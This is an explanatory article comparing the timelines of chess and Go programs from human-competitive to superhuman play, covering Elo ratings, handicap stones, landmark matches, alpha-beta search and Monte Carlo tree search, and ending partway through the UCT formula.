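# From human-competitive to superhuman play in Go and chess: the two timelines compared

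## What do human-competitive and superhuman mean in chess and Go?

Computer programs now play both chess and Go better than any living person, but they seem to have reached that level at very different speeds. Chess programs took about nine years to go from beating a grandmaster (the highest title in chess) to beating the world champion in a match, which IBM's Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Go, what looks like the same step took nineteen months. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the professional Fan Hui in October 2015 and Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017.

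Whether the step from human-competitive to superhuman play is the same in chess and Go depends on where it is taken to start and end. People have used "ten years" to describe several different intervals in the two histories, some ending when a champion lost and others when champions stopped hoping to win. Comparing the games therefore requires fixed thresholds before any dates are assigned.

Chess is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player wins by checkmate, an attack that the enemy king cannot escape, but many games between strong players end in a draw. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, which has 19 lines by 19 in the full game. Stones never move, but a player can remove enemy stones by surrounding them. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so White receives a few points in compensation,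 called komi, which usually includes a half point to prevent ties.

A chess or Go program looks ahead through its own moves and the possible replies, then evaluates the positions where it stops, because it can almost never search to the end of the game. Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* treats the balance between search and evaluation as one of the main things that decide how well a program plays. A program can get stronger by searching deeper or by evaluating positions better. The number of positions grows exponentially with depth, so each further move takes several times as much computing as the one before.

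### Chess ratings, and what they cannot compare

Chess players carry an Elo rating, which takes its name from Arpad Elo, the physicist who devised the system. Only the difference between two ratings carries any information. If one player stands d points above another, and a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, then the stronger player's average result per game should be:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

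For a difference of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, ten to that power is 0.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 is 0.76. The stronger player can therefore expect 76 points from 100 games. The formula doesn't determine the number of draws, so this score could come from 76 wins and 24 losses or from 52 wins and 48 draws. For a difference of 665 points, the exponent is −1.66, ten to that power is 0.022, and the expected score is 0.979, which leaves the weaker player about two points in 100 games. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a printed table that follows a slightly different curve and gives 0.76 and 0.99 for the same two differences.

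ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* compared the formula's predictions with actual games and found that favourites in the middle range score slightly less than predicted. In the 836 games where the rating gap was exactly 400 points, the stronger players scored 88.2 percent, while the formula gives 90.9. This difference hardly matters for dating a threshold, but the habit of comparing ratings from separate groups of players matters much more.

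Adding 300 points to the rating of every player in a closed group would not change the differences between ratings or the predictions based on them, so no game within the group could reveal the change. FIDE calls its own scale arbitrary for this reason. Lichess, a large online chess site, tells its users that they cannot compare ratings from different servers. Ratings also do not measure the quality of a player's moves. CNRS News points out that a player can win while playing badly if the opponent plays worse.

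Chess engines, or strong chess programs, earn nearly all their ratings by playing one another. Chessdom's *New record* reported that Stockfish, a free open-source engine, had reached 3707 points after scoring 61 percent in 260 games against opponents with an average rating of 3625. The arithmetic is right, since 61 percent is worth about 80 points, but the opponents' ratings came from engine games too. TechSpot compared a similar figure, 3653, with the Norwegian grandmaster Magnus Carlsen's highest rating and put Stockfish nearly 800 points ahead. Stockfish would certainly beat Carlsen, but a rating earned almost entirely against other engines doesn't establish the size of that gap.

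The ratings on an engine list may all be too high or too low relative to human ratings. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which tested engines against each other for about four decades, had to correct for this repeatedly. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it kept lowering its entire list between 1985 and 1989, once by about 70 points, and took off another 100 in 2000 because the top engines were rated too high compared with humans.

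The same difference in strength can also span more points on one rating scale than on another. The Computer Chess Index (2026), an engine-only list, tested some of its engines on Lichess and found that a Lichess rating was roughly the index rating divided by 1.82, plus 987. The index describes this formula as an approximation, and Lichess ratings are not FIDE ratings. If it holds, though, a lead of 665 points on the index shrinks to about 365 on Lichess, and the expected score drops from 98 percent to 89. Recent games between top engines and top humans would be better evidence, but there are hardly any. The usual substitute, described by a contributor to *Real engines Elo compared to humans?*, a 2021 thread on a forum for chess programmers, is to compare new engines with old ones that played people years ago.

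### Go ranks and handicap stones

Go players have a better way to measure the gap between unequal opponents than chess players do. Amateur grades run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan. Grace (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that the grades near the top are closer together than those below. When two players of different strength meet, the weaker one takes Black and places handicap stones before White's first move. Amateurs usually use about one stone for each grade of difference.

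For the history of computer Go this is a great convenience. A program that would lose every even game (a game in which neither side gets a head start) still has a measurable strength, namely the number of stones with which it begins to win. Nick Wedd's site computer-go.info lists the public games between people and leading programs, from 1986 onwards, under the title Human-Computer Go Challenges. A companion page, computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, converts the games on the full board to a single scale by these rules:

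- One amateur grade equals one stone.
- One professional grade equals a third of a stone. Professional 1 dan sits at amateur 6⅓ dan, so professional 9 dan comes out at amateur 9 dan.
- A handicap of n stones is worth n − ½ stones. (White has the first move once the stones are down, which takes back half a move.)

In March 2014 the program Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda, a professional 9 dan, with a four-stone handicap. Yoda counts as amateur 9 dan and the four stones count as 3½, so the game is evidence that Crazy Stone played at about amateur 5½ dan or better. The program MoGo has both won and lost such games, which gives a lower and an upper bound on its strength. In August 2008 it beat Myungwan Kim, a professional 8 dan, with nine stones, which puts the lower bound at 1 kyu or slightly above. Six weeks later it lost to him twice with seven stones, which puts the upper bound at about 2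 dan.

That bracket is less neat than it looks, because MoGo ran on 800 nodes in August and 200 in September. computer-go.info acknowledges such problems in its data. The hardware ranges from two-core laptops to AlphaGo's 1,202 processors, the human ranks come from national and online systems that differ considerably, and the conversion assumes that a stone means the same at every level of play. Wedd's graphs leave a margin of one stone on either side of each result, and it would be unwise to read them more precisely than that.

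### Three thresholds

All three thresholds concern even games of the full version of chess or Go. MoGo's win in an even game against a professional 5 dan in March 2008 does not count here because it was played on a 9×9 practice board.

A program is *human-competitive* if it can win some even games, at tournament pace, against grandmasters in chess or professionals in Go. It is *superhuman* if it can be expected to win more than half of its even games against the best living player, counting a draw in chess as half a win. A one-point lead on a shared Elo scale would be enough. It is *uncontested* once the best players no longer expect to win even games in normal play and ask for a head start, such as handicap stones in Go or an extra pawn in chess. This last threshold is practical because applying it requires only a record of what the players ask for, not a common scale.

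The gap between the two thresholds is the gap between an ordinary master and the best player alive. In chess that is roughly 350 points, from the 2500 of a typical grandmaster to Kasparov's highest rating of 2851. By the rating formula, Kasparov would have scored 88 percent against such a grandmaster. In Go, on Wedd's conversion, the professional ranks span 2⅔ stones from lowest to highest. Chess points and Go stones can't be compared directly, which is one reason to compare the two games in years.

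Human-competitive play is easy to prove because the definition requires only a few wins. Superhuman play is harder to prove because it concerns expected results over many games, and a champion plays a program only a few times. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0, but a program exactly as strong as Ke Jie would win all three games one time in eight, and a program with only a 37 percent chance of winning each game would do so one time in twenty. A six-game chess match is not much stronger evidence. If no game is drawn, a player who is 100 rating points weaker wins the match about one time in eight.

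*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research project on the history and future of AI, dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the engine Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on the SSDF list, compared with Kasparov's 2851. Using a rating lead as the criterion, rather than Deep Blue's 1997 victory, moves the date nine years later and roughly doubles the chess interval given at the start of this comparison.

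The year 2006 is also uncertain, because it depends on the overall level of the ratings in an engine list. If the SSDF list was still off by 100 points, the size of the correction in 2000, an engine had either passed Kasparov's best rating by the end of 2002 (if the ratings were too low) or did not pass it until 2008 (if they were too high). The list draws on thousands of games, but these were played between engines, while the match had the right human opponent but too few games. On balance, the rating lead is still the better evidence for a claim about averages, if 2006 is read as "some time in the 2000s".

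For Go, Grace makes up for the small sample with a second comparison. In October 2017 DeepMind revealed a new version of AlphaGo that had won 89 of 100 games against the version Ke Jie faced. If the older version could win more than 11 percent of its games against Ke Jie, the newer one should win more than half. The older version had won all three of its games against him, which would happen only about once in 750 attempts if its chance in each game were 11 percent. The argument assumes that a result between two programs carries over to a human opponent, which the engine lists give reason to doubt. But even if the newer version's rating lead is divided by 1.82, the factor from the Computer Chess Index, the older version needs to win only 24 percent of its games against Ke Jie for the newer one to win more than half. The 2017 date for superhuman Go therefore looks safe with or without that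 adjustment.

Another weakness of matches is that the human may not know the program, and playing more games would not remove it. In November 1997 three Taiwanese trainee professionals, each about amateur 6 dan, gave 11 stones to Handtalk, then the leading Go program, and two of them lost. The conversion puts Handtalk between 5 and 6 kyu. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur of 5 kyu, gave it 17 stones (20 according to the commentary on computer-go.info) and won, which would make it 21 kyu at best, some sixteen grades below the first estimate. Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but Wedd thinks it more significant that he had spent many games finding out what Handtalk did badly. Wedd adds that the problem shrank from 2008, when the leading programs began to choose their moves with a strong random element and opponents could no longer get them to repeat a blunder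 at will.

A champion who meets a program for the first time, like the trainees and unlike Gailly, has had no chance to look for its weak spot. Playing thousands of rated games deals with luck, but it doesn't solve this problem if all the opponents are engines and no person has had time to look for the weak spot.

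## How long did chess programs take to pass the best players?

Chess programs took 40 years to get from their first complete game to a match victory over the world champion, but they may not yet have been stronger than him by then. The lesser-known matches of the following decade are better evidence of when programs became superhuman.

### From the first full game to the first grandmaster

Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote the rules of a chess program in 1948. No computer could run it then, so Turing worked out its moves by hand. In 1956 a program on the MANIAC computer at Los Alamos beat a novice at a reduced form of chess on a board of 36 squares. In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 became the first to play complete games of ordinary chess. It took eight minutes per move, according to Internet Chess Club's *A Chronology of Computer Chess* (2025). AI Impacts gives it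 a rating of about 800, which is beginner level. AI Impacts took that number from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec but could not find his source, so the starting point of the chess timeline is a guess, though probably a reasonable one.

Ten years later programs were playing like ordinary club members. Richard Greenblatt, a student at MIT, wrote Mac Hack VI in 1966 for a machine that could examine about ten positions a second. In 1967 it beat a player rated 1510 at the Massachusetts State Championship, the first game that a computer won in a human tournament. By the end of 1968 it had a rating of 1529 on the scale of the US federation, where the average was near 1500. (American ratings of that period run about 100 points higher than FIDE's.)

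David Levy, the Scottish champion, did not expect programs to keep improving at that rate. In 1968 he bet that none would beat him in a match within ten years. According to the Internet Chess Club, he bet $2,500 after the computer scientist John McCarthy told him in Edinburgh that one would. In September 1978, just as the time ran out, Levy played Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, which three students at Northwestern University had begun a decade earlier. Levy, who was rated 2320, won the bet by taking a 3½–1½ lead after five of the six scheduled games. Chess 4.7 won one game, however, and Levy later lost a match 4–0 to Deep Thought in December 1989.

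Programs reached master level, about 2200 on the American scale, in the early 1980s. Cray Blitz won the 1981 Mississippi State Championship, winning all five of its games and earning a rating of 2258. Belle, a special-purpose chess machine from Bell Laboratories, scored 8½ out of 12 at the 1983 US Open, a performance rating of 2363. Grandmasters were still stronger. J. H. Donner beat Belle in an exhibition game in 1982, and in June 1985 Kasparov played 32 home chess computers at the same time in Hamburg and won every game.

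Two machines from Carnegie Mellon University have a claim to the first win over a grandmaster, both from 1988. In September, HiTech beat Arnold Denker 3½–½ in a four-game match, but Denker was 74 and rated 2300, well below a typical grandmaster. In November, Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, who had once been among the best players in the world, at the Software Toolworks Championship in California. Deep Thought scored 6½ out of 8 and shared first place with the English grandmaster Tony Miles, ahead of the former world champion Mikhail Tal. Larsen's defeat is the more convincing start for human-competitive chess, though using Denker's instead would move the date by only two months.

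Kasparov granted that Larsen was a strong grandmaster but said that "a computer will never beat Karpov or me", Internet Chess Club reports. For some years the results supported him. He won both games of a match against Deep Thought in October 1989, and Anatoly Karpov beat it in February 1990. Lesser grandmasters also kept winning for a while. In the Harvard Cup, a series of contests between teams of grandmasters and teams of programs, the programs took 2½ of 16 points in 1989 and 12½ of 36 in 1995. The grandmasters were still winning by nearly two to one seven years after Larsen's loss, mostly against programs for ordinary computers.

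### How alpha-beta search works

Nearly all the programs from Mac Hack onwards looked ahead using alpha-beta search, which greatly reduces the computation needed without changing the move the program chooses.

Suppose a program has three possible moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The program scores each of the nine resulting positions by adding up the value of its own pieces (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen) and subtracting the opponent's total. A sensible opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so each move is worth only the lowest of its three scores. The program should choose the move whose lowest score is highest. This rule is called minimax, and a program that follows it without shortcuts has to score all nine positions.

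Alpha-beta search reaches the same choice with six:

| Program's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | What the move is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| B | −3 | skipped | skipped | −3 at most |
| C | +4 | 0 | skipped | 0 at most |

1. The program scores all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees it at least +1, an extra pawn.
2. It turns to B, and the first reply costs it a knight. The other two replies might be better or worse for the program, but the opponent would not choose a reply that let the program off more lightly. B is worth −3 at most, which is already less than A, so the program drops it.
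3. The first reply to C leaves the program four points up, so C could still be best. The second reply brings the score down to 0. C can no longer beat A either, and the program skips the last position and plays A.

The same reasoning works for both players in a deeper tree. The program tracks two numbers as it searches: alpha, the best score it can already guarantee itself, and beta, the lowest score to which the opponent can already hold it. Once alpha reaches beta, the rest of that branch cannot affect the choice, so the program stops searching it.

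The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the reply that wins the knight had come last, the program would have scored all three replies to B, so programs try captures and other promising moves first. If every position has b moves and the search goes d levels deep (a level is one move by one player), plain minimax scores b^d positions. Alpha-beta search scores 2·b^(d/2) − 1 if the ordering is perfect and d is even. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so alpha-beta with perfect ordering cuts a six-level search from about 1.8 billion positions to about 86,000.

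With perfect ordering, each further level also multiplies the work by an average of about 5.9, the square root of 35, instead of by 35. Real programs seem to have come close to this. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) quotes an estimate by the computer-chess writers David Levy and Monroe Newborn that a program needs six times the speed to search one more level.

Counting pieces is a crude way to judge a chess position, but it works better when a program applies it further ahead, because many mistakes lose a piece within a few moves. A program that looks only two levels ahead will miss a trap that takes its knight on the fourth, but if it looks four levels ahead, it can avoid the loss without any knowledge of traps. Faster machines could therefore improve a program without any added chess knowledge. Programmers did add knowledge too, such as the safety of the king and the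 placing of the pawns, and Deep Blue's evaluation went far beyond counting pieces.

Ken Thompson, one of Belle's designers, measured the effect of search depth in the 1970s by having versions of Belle that differed only in depth play each other. Grace reports that each additional level added about 200 rating points between 1400 and 2000, and less above that. Mac Hack examined ten positions a second and the Deep Blue of 1997 examined 200 million, an increase large enough for a little over nine more levels if each level multiplies the positions by six. At 200 points a level, Mac Hack's successors should have gained almost 1,900 points, which would have put Deep Blue far above any human player. They actually gained something like 1,300 or 1,400, even with thirty years of software improvements. So the returns did shrink, but slowly enough that faster computers kept improving programs through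 the whole range of human skill.

It is harder to settle how much of the improvement came from hardware. Grace estimates about half, from very noisy data. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that differences in computing power explain 88 percent of the variation in ratings among chess programs since 1957 (about 242 points for every tenfold increase). But software improved over the same years, so the 88 percent includes much of its effect too. The paper also cites a study in which a modern program running on a single 100 MHz computer from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level. Grace's estimate is probably closer to the truth.

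### What Deep Blue's victory showed

The Deep Thought team moved to IBM and built Deep Blue. In Philadelphia in February 1996, Deep Blue won the opening game of a six-game match against Kasparov, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer at regular tournament pace. A program called Chess Genius had knocked him out of a tournament in 1994, but in rapid chess. Kasparov then won three games and drew two to win the match 4–2. Thompson and colleagues give 1996 as the year when Deep Blue beat the champion, but that is true only of the opening game.

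The rematch took place in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997. IBM had upgraded the machine, which now combined 30 ordinary processors with 480 chips built only for chess. Kasparov won the first game and lost the second, and the next three were drawn. In the sixth he chose a risky opening line, expecting that a machine would not give up a knight unless it had calculated a concrete gain. Deep Blue gave up the knight, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves, which gave Deep Blue the match by 3½–2½.

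Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 proved that a computer could compete with the best player in the world over a week of serious chess, which many people had doubted. It is much weaker evidence that Deep Blue was the better player. A score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points, but a rough 95 percent range runs from 140 points weaker than Kasparov to 300 points stronger. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position where analysts later found a draw, which would have made the match 3–3 if the other results had stayed the same. He would have played the later games differently with a different score, however. He also missed a win in the fifth game. Over their 1996 and 1997 matches combined, he was still ahead by 6½ to 5½, though he did not face the same machine both times.

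The match conditions also matter. IBM's team could study hundreds of Kasparov's games, but Kasparov asked for Deep Blue's recent games and got none. The rules let the programmers adjust the program between games, and they fixed weaknesses that the match had exposed. Kasparov suspected that a human had chosen some of the moves in the second game. IBM denied it and later published the machine's logs. There is no good reason to believe the accusation, but IBM refused a rematch, so no one found out how Deep Blue would have done against a champion who had prepared for it.

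AI Impacts has given two dates for when chess programs became superhuman. In its 2020 study, it favors 2006, based on the programs' rating lead. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* gives 1997, but that year's match does not establish that programs were superhuman.

### From drawn matches to Kramnik's defeat

After 1997 the challengers were mostly commercial programs, and their early results fell short of Deep Blue's. In 1998 Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, by 5–3, but six of the eight games were fast, and Anand won the pair played at tournament pace by 1½–½. In 2000 Deep Junior scored 4½ out of 9 against grandmasters at an elite tournament in Dortmund. Its performance rating of 2703 would have been excellent for a human player but was about 150 points below Kasparov's best rating.

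The main matches that followed, with the program's result given first, were these:

| Date | Program | Opponent | Score | Program's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4–4 | 2, 4, 2 |
| January–February 2003 | Deep Junior | Garry Kasparov | 3–3 | 1, 4, 1 |
| November 2003 | X3D Fritz | Garry Kasparov | 2–2 | 1, 2, 1 |
| October 2004 | Hydra, Fritz, Deep Junior | Ruslan Ponomariov, Veselin Topalov, Sergey Karjakin | 8½–3½ | 6, 5, 1 |
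| June 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5½–½ | 5, 1, 0 |
| November 2005 | Hydra, Junior, Fritz | Ponomariov, Alexander Khalifman, Rustam Kasimdzhanov | 8–4 | 5, 6, 1 |
| November–December 2006 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4–2 | 2, 4, 0 |

Kramnik had taken the classical world title from Kasparov in 2000, so the 2002 and 2003 matches pitted programs against the two strongest players of the time. The programs won four games, lost four and drew ten. An even score over eighteen games, three times as many as in Deep Blue's match, suggests that the two sides were within roughly 110 rating points of each other. This is hard to reconcile with the view that machines had surpassed champions in 1997, unless the commercial programs were much weaker than Deep Blue, which is possible because they ran on far smaller computers.

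Kramnik's 2002 match is also a fairer test than Kasparov's in 1997. The programmers froze Deep Fritz well before the start and gave Kramnik a copy to practise against for several months. He could also adjourn a game that passed 56 moves and analyse it overnight with the program's help. His preparation helped at first, and he won the second and third games with quiet play, building long-term advantages beyond the program's search depth. He then lost the fifth through a blunder and the sixth after an unsound sacrifice, resigning the sixth in a position he could probably have drawn.

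From 2004 the results are no longer close. In the last four contests the programs scored 26 points out of 36 and lost two games. The most one-sided result was a 5½–½ win over Adams by Hydra, a machine with 64 processors and custom chips. Adams was ranked seventh in the world at the time, with a rating about 100 points below Kasparov's peak. A program as strong as Kasparov at his peak would score just under four points on average in six games against him. Some commentators blamed Adams for preparing badly, so his match alone is limited evidence. But Ponomariov's win against Fritz on 21 November 2005 is the last known victory by a person over a leading program in normal tournament conditions.

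Kramnik's second match, in Bonn from 25 November to 5 December 2006, is the closest to a clean comparison with a reigning champion. He again had a copy of Deep Fritz some weeks in advance, and he could see the program's screen while it was still following its library of opening moves. He played in the same careful style, but this time he drew four games and won none. He lost the second game by overlooking a checkmate on the next move, a blunder that has little to do with the program's strength, and lost the last after taking risks to save the match. Without the blunder, the margin would have been one point instead of two.

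Deep Fritz ran on a computer with two Intel processors and examined eight million positions a second, one twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. Yet it beat a better-prepared champion by a wider margin, which is about the clearest sign of better software in the matches.

### The rating list and the year 2006

The Swedish list puts the crossover in the same period. Shredder 9 topped the list with 2808 points at the end of 2005, still below Kasparov's 2851, and Rybka 1.2 passed him in June 2006. The testers ran both programs on an ordinary PC with a 1200 MHz processor.

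The Swedish list shows when software on a modest PC overtook the best human rating, which explains much of the nine-year gap between Deep Blue's match and the rating crossover. Deep Blue never appeared on the list. At the end of 1997 the leader was HIARCS 6.0, a program for home computers, with 2418 points, about 430 below Kasparov's peak. A special-purpose machine could have passed the best human rating years before PC software did, and Hydra quite likely did.

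The type of machine also affects how long the climb from human-competitive to superhuman took. It took nearly 18 years from Deep Thought in 1988 to Rybka in 2006, but Deep Thought ran on purpose-built hardware and Rybka on a PC. On the Swedish list alone, the leader passed 2500, a typical grandmaster's rating, during 1999 and took about seven more years to pass Kasparov. A program can win some games against grandmasters well before it equals them, so the count could instead begin at 2300, where a program would be expected to score about a quarter of the points against a player rated 2500. The climb then starts in 1995 and takes eleven years. For special machines, it took eight and a half years if Deep Blue was already superhuman, and up to about sixteen and a half if Hydra was the first.

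The crossover date also depends on the link between engine and human ratings, which the Swedish association set in 2000 using games against people. After that, the top rating rose from 2607 to 2902 through games between engines. Dividing that 295-point gain by the Computer Chess Index's factor of 1.82 reduces it to 162 points against people, which puts Rybka 1.2 at about 2769. The crossover would then move to 2008, though the factor was measured on Lichess and may well be too large here.

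A smaller problem with the human rating shifts the crossover date in the other direction. Kasparov reached 2851 in 1999 and retired from competition in 2005, and the best active players of 2006 were rated only slightly above 2800. Measured against them, the list's crossover comes earlier, in 2004 or 2005. The match results don't depend on either correction, and they turned decisively in the programs' favor in the same few years. For the best programs on the best available hardware, 2004 to 2006 is a well-supported range.

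### Steady progress and the jump of 2008

A program that gains 50 points a year will take several years to cross the last few hundred points below the champion, but a sudden gain of 500 points could skip most of them. AI Impacts looked for such jumps in the Swedish list by taking the top rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, fitting a straight line to past progress, and measuring how far each new record exceeded it. It calls these jumps discontinuities and expresses their size in years of progress at the earlier rate.

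The study found no discontinuity of ten years or more. The largest was about four years and came in 2008, when the top rating rose from 2935 to 3238. The top rating had risen by an average of 57 points a year from 1984 to 2007, so the 303-point gain equals a little over five years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the one year of progress expected anyway leaves about four.

Part of the jump came from faster hardware. In 2008 the association replaced its old test computer with one that had four processor cores, each running at twice the speed. Grace reports that the average program on the list gained 120 points from the change. The new leader, Deep Rybka 3, arrived at the same time and also produced large jumps on two other lists that had kept their hardware. Subtracting the 120 points leaves a gain of 183, which put the new program about two years ahead of the trend.

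The record is closer to linear over decades than from one year to the next. The top rating fell by 11 points in 1991 and rose by 134 in 1999. The association's own corrections may also hide some progress, since lowering the whole list by 100 points would hide nearly two years of gains. They could not hide a jump equal to ten years of progress, which would be about 570 points. A more serious limitation is that the list covers only standard computers and begins in 1984, so it would miss any leap made by a machine like Deep Thought or Deep Blue.

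Thompson and colleagues partly fill that gap. Their history of chess programs goes back to Bernstein, includes special machines, and relies on games against people up to 2006. They found an average gain of 37.6 points a year, slower than the Swedish list's 57. An older estimate by L. Stephen Coles, which Grace cites, gives about 40 points a year from 1960 to the early 1990s. The rates differ partly because they cover different periods and use different rating scales. At any of these rates, programs would need about six to nine years to gain the 350 points between a typical grandmaster and Kasparov's peak.

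Even the 2008 jump barely changed the long-run pace. The top rating on the Swedish list rose by only three points over the next five years, and by 2013 it was back in line with the earlier trend.

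## Why were Go programs so weak for so long, and what changed in 2006?

By 2006, when Vladimir Kramnik lost his second match against Deep Fritz, chess programs had reached the level of the best human players. The best Go programs were still only about as strong as a middling club player, although people had been writing them for nearly forty years and could use the same fast computers. A new search method appeared that year, and by 2012 a Go program could beat a professional 9 dan with a head start of four stones.

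### The hand-built programs

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. The program gave each stone some influence over the points around it, positive for Black and negative for White, and used the total at each empty point to guess who controlled it. Progress after that was slow. A 1983 article put the best programs at about 20 kyu, the level of someone who has recently learned the rules, and many of them played only on smaller boards.

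From 1985 to 2000 a Taiwanese foundation set up by Ing Chang-ki ran a yearly tournament for Go programs. The winner could challenge three strong young players, usually trainee professionals. There was a prize for winning at each of a series of handicaps, from 17 stones down to an even match, which was worth 40 million Taiwanese dollars (over a million US dollars). According to computer-go.info's list of these games, the program Goliath won with 17 stones in 1991, and Handtalk won with 15 and 13 stones in 1995 and with 11 in 1997. Three programs tried the next handicap, nine stones, between 1998 and 2000 and lost all nine games.

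Chen Zhixing, a retired chemistry professor from Guangzhou, wrote Handtalk. Like its rivals, the program relied on hand-coded Go knowledge, such as pattern libraries and rules for judging groups of stones, and used small local searches to check whether a group could escape capture. Adding knowledge did not reliably help. Chen reported in computer-go.info's press page *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup* (1998) that his new program, which had more knowledge and handled patterns differently, had won only a third of more than fifty games against the old Handtalk.

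The programmers' answers to a question on the same page show how far Go programs were from chess programs. Chess programs normally keep searching while the opponent thinks, because any extra time makes them stronger. Of the nine Go programs whose programmers answered, eight did nothing during the opponent's turn, and the ninth used less than 5 percent of that time. TurboGo's programmer wrote that his program had plenty of time.

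Handtalk's win with an eleven-stone handicap in 1997 suggests a strength of about 6 kyu, but other evidence from those years varies widely. Chen's new program won an even game against a ten-year-old girl whom the Japanese Go association had graded 1 dan. The British Go Association's *Computer / Human Go Challenge* put Go4++, the winner of the 1999 tournament, at about 8 kyu. In 1998, however, Martin Müller, an amateur 5 dan who wrote Go programs himself, gave The Many Faces of Go 29 stones and won, and programs on the Internet Go Server were rated only 15 to 20 kyu in 2003. The low figures seem to come mostly from opponents who knew the programs, as in the amateur Jean-loup Gailly's win over Handtalk, so 6 kyu is a fair estimate of Handtalk's strength only against opponents unfamiliar with it.

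Hand-built programs did become harder to exploit. Gailly also beat Go++ in 1998 when giving it 20 stones, but by 2003 he had lost to it when giving nine. The programs made no visible progress against strong players. Between 1997 and 2006, no program on the list beat a player of near-professional strength with a handicap of fewer than eleven stones, though few tried. According to computer-go.info, faster processors made little difference to Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, while chess programs kept gaining from them.

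### Why chess methods failed in Go

Go makes both parts of a classical chess program harder: the alpha-beta search and the quick evaluation of the positions where it stops.

*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a review of the field, gives about 200 possible moves per turn in Go and 37 in chess, and about 300 turns per game in Go and 57 in chess. Even with perfect move ordering, each extra level of an alpha-beta search would multiply the work by about 14 in Go (the square root of 200) and about 6 in chess. With that ordering, a machine as fast as Deep Blue could search about 13 levels deep in chess in three minutes, but not quite 9 in Go.

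Searching nine levels deep would still help a lot if the program could judge the positions it reached. Results on the 9×9 board suggest that judging them was the bigger problem. Coulom (2006) pointed out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that 9×9 Go has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves per turn. If size had been the main obstacle, chess methods should have worked there, but they had not produced a program that could beat experienced players.

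Counting stones is far less useful for evaluating a position in Go than counting pieces is in chess, because a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. A group of twenty stones with two eyes may be central to a winning position. If it can make only one eye, it is dead, and the opponent gets about forty points, twenty for the prisoners and twenty for the space they leave. One move may decide whether the group lives, and a program may need a long separate search to find out. A full board can contain a dozen such groups, some of which depend on the fate of their neighbours.

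A chess program also tries to stop its search at a quiet position, where neither side is about to capture anything, so the piece count won't change on the next move. Coulom observed that this does not work in Go, where most positions remain unsettled even when no capture is available. A stone may also not matter until a hundred moves later, when fighting elsewhere reaches it. According to the same review of the field, the best evaluation functions programmers had written for Go judged positions at the level of a beginner.

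### Random games as a way of judging positions

A Go position is very hard to judge in the middle of the game but easy to score at the end, when the board is nearly full. A program can therefore evaluate a position by playing random moves for both sides until the game ends, and repeating this many times. Each of these games is called a playout, and a side's score is the share of playouts it wins. The program needs no rules about eyes or groups, because a group that is hard to kill will survive in most playouts.

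*Monte Carlo Permutation Search* (2025) credits Gobble, Bernd Brügmann's 1993 program, as the first to collect statistics from random games of Go. Hand-built programs played better, and the field treated the idea as a curiosity for ten years, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). In 2003 Bruno Bouzy, who had written one of the hand-built programs of 1998, revived the idea with Bernard Helmstetter. They found that a program could choose fairly sensible moves without any evaluation function.

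Random playouts have a serious flaw, however. Suppose a Black move threatens a large white group, and only one of White's hundred possible replies saves it. When White's moves are chosen at random, White plays that reply immediately in only 1 percent of the playouts, so the threat looks excellent even though any club player would answer it correctly. Running more playouts reduces the random variation in the estimate but does not remove this bias.

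### The four steps of Monte Carlo tree search

Rémi Coulom's solution was to remember the early moves of the playouts in a tree and to use their results to steer later ones. This is Monte Carlo tree search. The program keeps two numbers for each position in the tree: how many simulations have passed through it, and how many of them were wins. It then repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, it moves down the tree, choosing at each turn a move that has done well so far or that it has rarely tried.
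2. **Expand.** When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. **Simulate.** It plays a random game from there to the end.
4. **Update.** It adds the result to the record of every position it passed through on the way down.

At the end, the program typically plays the move that it has tried most often.

These steps correct the mistake about the threatened group. White's saving reply gets its own branch in the tree, and after a few simulations it has a better record for White than the other 99. The program then sends more of its simulations through that reply, and the success rate of Black's threat falls. Early in the search, a move's score is an average over mostly bad replies. As simulations accumulate, the score approaches the result against the best reply, which is what a chess program's minimax calculation finds. The tree also grows unevenly, with promising lines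 searched much deeper than the rest. This helps with the 200 moves per turn, because the program spends little time on most of them.

The difficult step is the first one. If the program always selects the move with the best record, it may abandon a good move after a few unlucky playouts. If it tries every move equally, it wastes most of its time. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published an answer in September 2006, taken from research on how a gambler should divide his plays between slot machines with unknown odds. Their method is called UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". In the notation of *Convolutional Monte Carlo Rollouts in Go* (2015), the program selects the move j with the highest value of:

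w_j / n_j + c · √(ln n / n_j)

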